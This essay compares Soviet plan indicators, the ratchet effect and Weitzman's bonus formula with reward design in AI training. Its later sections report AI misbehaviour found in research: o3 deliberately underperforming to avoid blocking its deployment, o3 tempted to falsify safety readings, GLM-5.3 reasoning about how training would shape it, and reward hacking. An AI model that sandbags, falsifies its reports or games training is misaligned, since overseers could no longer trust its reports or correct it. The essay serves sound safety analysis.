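The claim that no set of indicators could have worked is hard to test, because the Soviet government never gave one a fair trial. Hewett describes waves of reform in which years of debate led to a decree, slow implementation and then reversal, on paper or in practice. Falling growth doesn't settle the matter either, because the labour supply was becoming less favourable and natural resources were getting harder to extract, which would have slowed growth under any indicators.

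Most plausibly, the indicators determined which kind of gaming was rewarded, while uninformative prices and customers with little power explain why changing the indicators achieved so little. If so, the Soviet record is a weaker warning about AI than it first appears, because a developer can add rewards that draw on new information. For example, a program that runs a model's code provides information that a reward model doesn't have. The warning applies most strongly when a new reward has the same source as the old one, as when a single language model judges all 30 criteria in a rubric.

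### The ratchet effect and Weitzman's formula

Soviet managers also adapted to targets that planners hadn't set yet, because planners based future targets on current results (the ratchet effect). Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, calls this practice "an almost universal feature of economic planning". According to *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies*, by Bain, Miller and colleagues, the conventional view is that managers respond by producing less than they could.

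The 1976 paper separates this from a simpler problem. Even a manager who cares only about this year has reason to persuade planners that the factory can produce little, because a low target is easier to meet. From 1971, the Soviet government tried to solve that problem by paying more for output that an enterprise had promised in advance. Weitzman describes the scheme in three steps:

- Planners set a tentative target, T, and a tentative bonus fund, B.
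- The enterprise announces its own target, A. Each unit above T adds β roubles to the planned fund, and each unit below T subtracts β.
- The enterprise produces Q units. Each unit above A adds a further α roubles, and each unit short of A costs γ.

The bonus fund is then:

B + β(A − T) + α(Q − A), if Q is at least A

B + β(A − T) − γ(A − Q), if Q is less than A

The scheme rewards an honest target if α is less than β and β is less than γ. Soviet instructions required α to be at least 30 per cent below β and γ at least 30 per cent above it.

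Suppose planners propose 1,000 pumps and a fund of 10,000 roubles, with α at 7, β at 10 and γ at 13. The factory knows it can make 1,200:

| Announced target | Planned fund | Change after production | Final fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 | +1,400 | 11,400 |
| 1,200 | 12,000 | 0 | 12,000 |
| 1,400 | 14,000 | −2,600 | 11,400 |

If the factory promises too little, it earns only 7 roubles on each of the extra 200 pumps instead of 10. If it promises too much, it gains 10 roubles for each pump it can't deliver and then loses 13.

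A factory that is unsure of its output does best on average by announcing a target that it has this chance of meeting:

(γ − β) / (γ − α)

Here the chance is 3 / 6, or one half. If planners raise γ to 20, it becomes 10 / 13, or 77 per cent, so the factory announces a lower, safer target. If output is equally likely to fall anywhere between 1,100 and 1,300 pumps, the best announcement drops from 1,200 to about 1,146. Planners might want such caution for steel or other basic materials, where one factory's shortfall can stop work at many others. A manager who dislikes risk will announce an even lower target.

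Weitzman argues that each rate should reflect what a unit is worth to the country. β should reflect the value of a promised unit, α the value of an unexpected one, and γ the loss when a promised unit is not delivered. He found no evidence that Soviet planners had seriously analysed how to set the rates.

Counterplanning put this idea into practice. An enterprise could adopt a higher target than its superiors had set, and β was its reward for doing so. But the formula ensures honesty only if the enterprise ignores later years or trusts planners not to use its answer against it. Planners were supposed to set the numbers at the start of a five-year plan and not change them. Weitzman noted that the instructions vaguely allowed changes in extraordinary situations, and that the authorities had sometimes adjusted earlier schemes to even out bonuses between enterprises.

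Suppose the director considers the trouble of making the extra 200 pumps as bad as losing 600 roubles a year. If planners keep the tentative target at 1,000, promising and making 1,200 brings an extra 2,000 roubles a year, or 10,000 over five years, for 3,000 roubles' worth of trouble. If planners instead raise the tentative target to 1,200 after the first year and leave the tentative fund at 10,000, the director gains 2,000 roubles only once for the same 3,000 roubles' worth of trouble, and would have done better to make 1,000 pumps a year.

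Grigoriadis writes in lecture notes that counterplanning failed in practice because planners set a higher target in the next period. The mechanism is clear, but the size of the effect is uncertain, and Granick's figures for ministries showed no sign of a strong ratchet.

### Why a model in training seldom gains by holding back

Weitzman considers a simpler solution to both problems: abolish targets and pay a fixed rate for whatever the factory produces. He rejects it for a planned economy because planners need to know in advance what each factory will supply to the others. AI developers don't have this need, so they can give a correct answer the same reward throughout training, regardless of how well the model has already performed.

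GRPO has something like a ratchet. An answer that scores 0.6 has a positive advantage when its group averages 0.4, but a negative one once the model improves and the average rises to 0.8. A far-sighted manager in that position might keep the average low. But the GRPO update compares answers to the same problem from the same stage of training, and doesn't take future averages into account. If the model holds back on seven answers and scores 0.5 on each, but does its best on the eighth and scores 1, the eighth gets an advantage of about 2.6, and training makes holding back less likely.

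That correction works only if at least one answer does better than the others. If a model held back to the same degree on every attempt, comparing the attempts would not correct it. A model could do this on purpose only if it took into account how training would change it.

Some models occasionally reason about how training on their actions might change their later behaviour. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes this in GLM-5.3, a language model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Højmark and Newman work at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and similar risks. While reading transcripts from standard tests, they noticed that the model sometimes considered whether developers might train on its answers. For example, it reasoned that a bad action now could be reinforced and make similar actions more likely later.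 Nobody had prompted this, and the test environments didn't mention training or future models.

The transcripts came from tests of a finished model, which reasoned this way only occasionally and seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. The finding therefore doesn't show that GLM-5.3 hides its abilities to get an easier target. The concern is that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well in training and keep those goals. Højmark and Newman guess that the habit grew out of metagaming and reward-seeking during reinforcement learning. OpenAI has also found such reasoning in an internal model during reinforcement learning. That model sometimes avoided behaviour that training might reinforce, and sometimes considered what training might reinforce and went ahead anyway.

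In one test, o3 behaved more like the manager who hides capacity. The model answered questions after learning that a score above a certain level would prevent its deployment. It deliberately did badly in 1.7 per cent of attempts at a late stage of capability training, and in 10.8 per cent as a finished model. OpenAI also ran a version in which low scores would block deployment, and there the model's growing awareness of being tested disappeared. Models can thus respond to a future consequence, at least when it is stated in the task. They still differ greatly from a factory director, who expected next year's target to rise without being told and planned for it every year.

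### Other differences between factories and training runs

Several other differences affect whether adding an objective is likely to help:

| | Soviet planning | AI training | Effect on the case for adding objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating a trial | Planners couldn't replay a year with another indicator | Developers can restart from the same model with one reward changed | Strengthens it |
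| Inspecting output | Inspectors saw some of the goods | Developers can read any answer and often the reasoning behind it | Strengthens it, within limits |
| Held-out measures | National statistics relied on factories' own reports | Developers can keep tests and judges out of training | Strengthens it |
| Bargaining | Factories and ministries negotiated their targets | A model can't negotiate with a scoring program | Strengthens it |
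| Speed of search | A factory tried a few methods a year | A model makes thousands of scored attempts | Weakens it |
| Range of exploits | Managers used tricks that people could think of and carry out | Training can reinforce anything that scores well | Weakens it |

Being able to repeat a trial matters most when a developer doesn't know which new reward will do harm. Li and colleagues could train the same model under several aggregation rules, see most of them fail and discard the damaged models. A Soviet ministry that chose a bad indicator couldn't discard the factories that had adapted to it.

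Bargaining was a larger part of Soviet planning than the published plans suggest. *Soviet Planning Archives* (Markevich and Gregory, 2003) uses government files from the 1930s that outsiders couldn't read until the early 1990s. Each year's instructions for drawing up the plan started a new round of bargaining over the procedure alone. The heavy industry ministry worked on the 1934 plan in 13 phases and the 1939 plan in 19. The country's leaders mostly dealt with broad totals, such as the gross output of heavy industry, and left the detail to specialists. The government never formally approved a ministry's plan for its main physical products. Ministries worked from drafts and fought Gosplan to keep them as general as possible.

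The people judged by a Soviet indicator therefore helped shape it. A model has no such influence over a program that checks mathematical answers or over a careful set of tests, but it can influence scoring done by people or other models. In the *Alignment Tampering* experiment, the model's biased answers shaped the comparisons used to train the next reward model. Developers can also be as vague as the Soviet leadership about what they want, and they can't resolve that by running a repeatable experiment.

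Inspection has limits too. In one OpenAI test, o3 recorded readings that exceeded a safety threshold and had a strong incentive to falsify them. From late capability training to the finished model, misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent of attempts, and metagaming, or reasoning about being monitored or graded, fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent. The researchers couldn't yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had learned not to write down its thoughts about being tested. They had also needed extensive manual review to notice that o3 was using words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be monitoring or grading it.

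OpenAI warns that adding a penalty for suspicious reasoning to a model's training objectives may teach the model to avoid detection. The reasoning, which had been useful for inspecting the model, would then become another measure to game. It stays closer to a held-out measure if developers read it without rewarding or penalising it.

Training's speed at finding exploits is a reason against adding objectives, because each new reward can introduce flaws. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 exploits such a flaw. A factory that tried one new way of meeting its plan each month would take more than 800 years, on average, to find it. A training run of 500 steps, with 64 problems per step and 16 answers to each, makes 512,000 attempts and would find it about 51 times. GRPO would then strongly reinforce the exploit, as it does any rare success.

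Directors made up for some of this by thinking ahead and copying one another. They were also limited by what workers would do and what customers would notice. A director couldn't have met a plan for machinery with obviously useless output, but Yang and colleagues' models kept earning credit for repeated headings and placeholder lists. Soviet law also punished false reporting, whereas false reporting has no consequence for a model in training unless the reward or some other part of training penalizes it.

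Fast search is less dangerous when the developer's checks keep pace with it. Yang and colleagues' stronger judge revealed the decline soon after it began. Such a judge is too expensive to use on every training answer, but a developer needs it only for a sample. A Soviet planner who suspected that a new indicator was doing harm usually had to wait for the year's results.
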